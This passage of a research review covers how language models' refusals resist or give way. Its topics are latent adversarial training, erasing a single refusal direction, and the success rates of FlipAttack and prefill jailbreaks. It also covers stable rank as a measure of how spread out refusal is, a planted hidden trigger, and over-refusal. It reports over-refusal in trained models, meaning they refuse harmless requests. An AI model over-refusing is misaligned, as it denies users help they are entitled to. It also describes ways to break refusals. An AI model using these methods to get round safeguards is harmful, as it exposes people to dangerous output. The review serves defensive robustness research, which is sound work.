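Both methods made text attacks much less successful, and the overall difference between them (1.6 versus 2.1 percent) is not statistically significant. They differ more after erasure. After latent adversarial training, many refusals in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B depended on a single direction, although text attacks on these models rarely succeeded. A model's resistance to text attacks is therefore poor evidence of how it will respond to a change in its activations.

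In another experiment, Coalson and Hong gave Gemma-2-9B a simpler kind of refusal training, after which the text attack FlipAttack still succeeded 82 percent of the time. The attack reduced the activation along the model's refusal direction by 96 percent. When the researchers restored that component during generation, the success rate fell to zero, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80 percent. At least in this model, the attack worked by moving activations along the same direction that researchers manipulate directly.

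Fail-closed training did not stop every attack. FlipAttack still succeeded 21.5 percent of the time on the fail-closed Gemma-2-9B. The fail-closed Llama-3-8B complied with 84 to 88 percent of harmful requests when the attacker wrote the first few words of a compliant answer. Sheshadri and colleagues' version of Llama-3-8B complied with 6.8 percent in their own similar test, although the prompts and judges differed. Coalson and Hong also did not measure how large a push to its activations each model withstands, and erasure cannot show this.

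### Varied openings and stable rank

Varying the refusals in the training data might also spread refusal over more directions. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, which traces narrow refusal directions to repetitive openings, tests this idea using a quantity called stable rank. The calculation starts by subtracting the average harmless activation from the activation of each refused prompt. If the resulting differences are the rows of a matrix, then

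stable rank = total squared length of the rows / largest share of that total along any one direction

The squared lengths of the two differences (2, 0) and (0, 1) add up to 5. The direction (1, 0) accounts for 4 of this, more than any other direction, so the stable rank is 5/4, or 1.25. Two copies of (3, 4) have a stable rank of 1, because one direction accounts for the whole total. The pair (3, 4) and (4, −3) has a stable rank of 2, because the two are perpendicular and equally long.

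The same formula applies to the first words of refusals if each distinct first token counts as its own direction. The stable rank is then 1 divided by the share of the most common first token. It is 1.25 if 80 percent of refusals begin with "I", and 16 if 16 openings are equally common. The paper predicts that training on refusals with more varied openings will also raise the stable rank of the activations, so that erasing one direction removes less of the refusal.

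In the main test, the experimenter fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings. More openings gave a higher stable rank. At the point where each model first refused at least 60 percent of the time, erasing the estimated refusal direction also had less effect on models trained with more openings. The largest drop in refusal rate that erasure caused at any point in training was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16, a difference of seven questions out of 40.

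The test was partly adaptive because it estimated a new direction for each retrained model, using the same prompts for estimation and testing. But it always erased a single direction. If refusal had merely spread from one direction to two, an attacker who erased both might do as well as before. The experiment also did not include text attacks. The effect of erasure shrank as training continued, however many openings the model had learned.

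Stable rank does not measure the margin. If every difference between the harmful and harmless activations became ten times shorter, the stable rank would stay the same, but a much smaller push might end a refusal.

### Better scores without a wider margin

Training can also increase the measured margin without making refusal harder to break. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues limit the absolute size of the change to the activations, so a model could seem more robust only because training had made its activations longer.

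Training could also flatten the gradients that the search follows, so that the search fails even though a short harmful push still exists. The hardened Llama withstood every push in Jiang and colleagues' survey, but Schwinn and Geisler had already broken it with a better search on its input embeddings. Researchers should therefore test a retrained model with a different kind of search and count incoherent answers separately from refusals.

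Training a model to resist one kind of attack can weaken it against others. Casper and colleagues found that training an image classifier on small changes to its input often made it more vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks. They also found that, in some configurations, both ordinary and latent adversarial training made a language model respond more readily to a hidden trigger they had planted.

### When a larger margin is worse

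The two-number example also shows that widening the margin can make a model refuse harmless requests. Raising b from −5 to −2 made the model refuse at (0.3, 0.4), the point to which the search had pushed a harmful request. If a harmless request naturally has that activation, the model now refuses it, although it answered it before the training. A real model has many more dimensions in which to keep harmless requests apart from harmful ones that have been pushed this way, but the training step doesn't make it do so.

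How much this training seems to increase refusals of harmless requests depends on the test prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B still answered 99.8 percent of harmless requests after their training. On the harder XSTest prompts, Coalson and Hong found that a model trained by the same method answered only 60 percent, against 98 percent for the original model. With their own method the figure was 92 percent, but the training data included 200 other XSTest prompts, which may have helped.

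Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, proposed an explanation for why training on harmful prompts spills over onto harmless ones. They define a refusal preference margin for each prompt:

m = log(probability of a refusal) − log(probability of a helpful answer)

This margin, m, concerns the model's outputs, not its activations. It should be high for harmful prompts and well below zero for harmless ones.

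A training step on harmful prompts moves the weights against a gradient G. If g is the gradient for some other answer, the step raises that answer's log probability by about η(g·G), where η is the step size. For a harmless prompt, the margin therefore changes by about

η × (g_refusal·G − g_helpful·G)

Suppose the two products are 0.5 and 0.2 and η is 0.1. Each step then adds 0.03 to m. A prompt that starts at −2, where the helpful answer is about seven times as likely as the refusal, would reach +1 after 100 steps if nothing else changed. The refusal would then be more likely than the helpful answer, even though no training example paired a harmless request with a refusal. Chen and colleagues found the predicted imbalance in Llama-2-7B, where gradients from harmful prompts were more similar to gradients for refusing a harmless prompt than to gradients for answering it.

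The remedy keeps the harmful examples and adds harmless ones that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers. It strips the harmless examples' gradients of any component along the ten main directions of the harmful examples' gradients. A second term in the training loss separates the two kinds of prompt in the last layer's activations.

Llama-2-7B originally answered 26 percent of the prompts on a difficult over-refusal test. This rose to 66 percent with ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data and to 77 percent with the full method, so most of the gain came from the added examples. The model's refusal of harmful requests barely changed, staying at 96 percent on one safety benchmark and falling from 99.8 to 98.6 percent on another. Gemma-7B's compliance with XSTest prompts rose from 70 to 92 percent, and both of its safety scores improved.

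Training can lower a model's refusal preference margin on harmless prompts while the model still refuses nearly all harmful ones. But the main experiments did not change the activations, and Goyal and Daumé found that steering against over-refusal can make jailbreaks more successful even when the model still refuses plain harmful requests. Measuring the latent margin on harmful prompts before and after this training would show whether the model's refusals had become easier to break.
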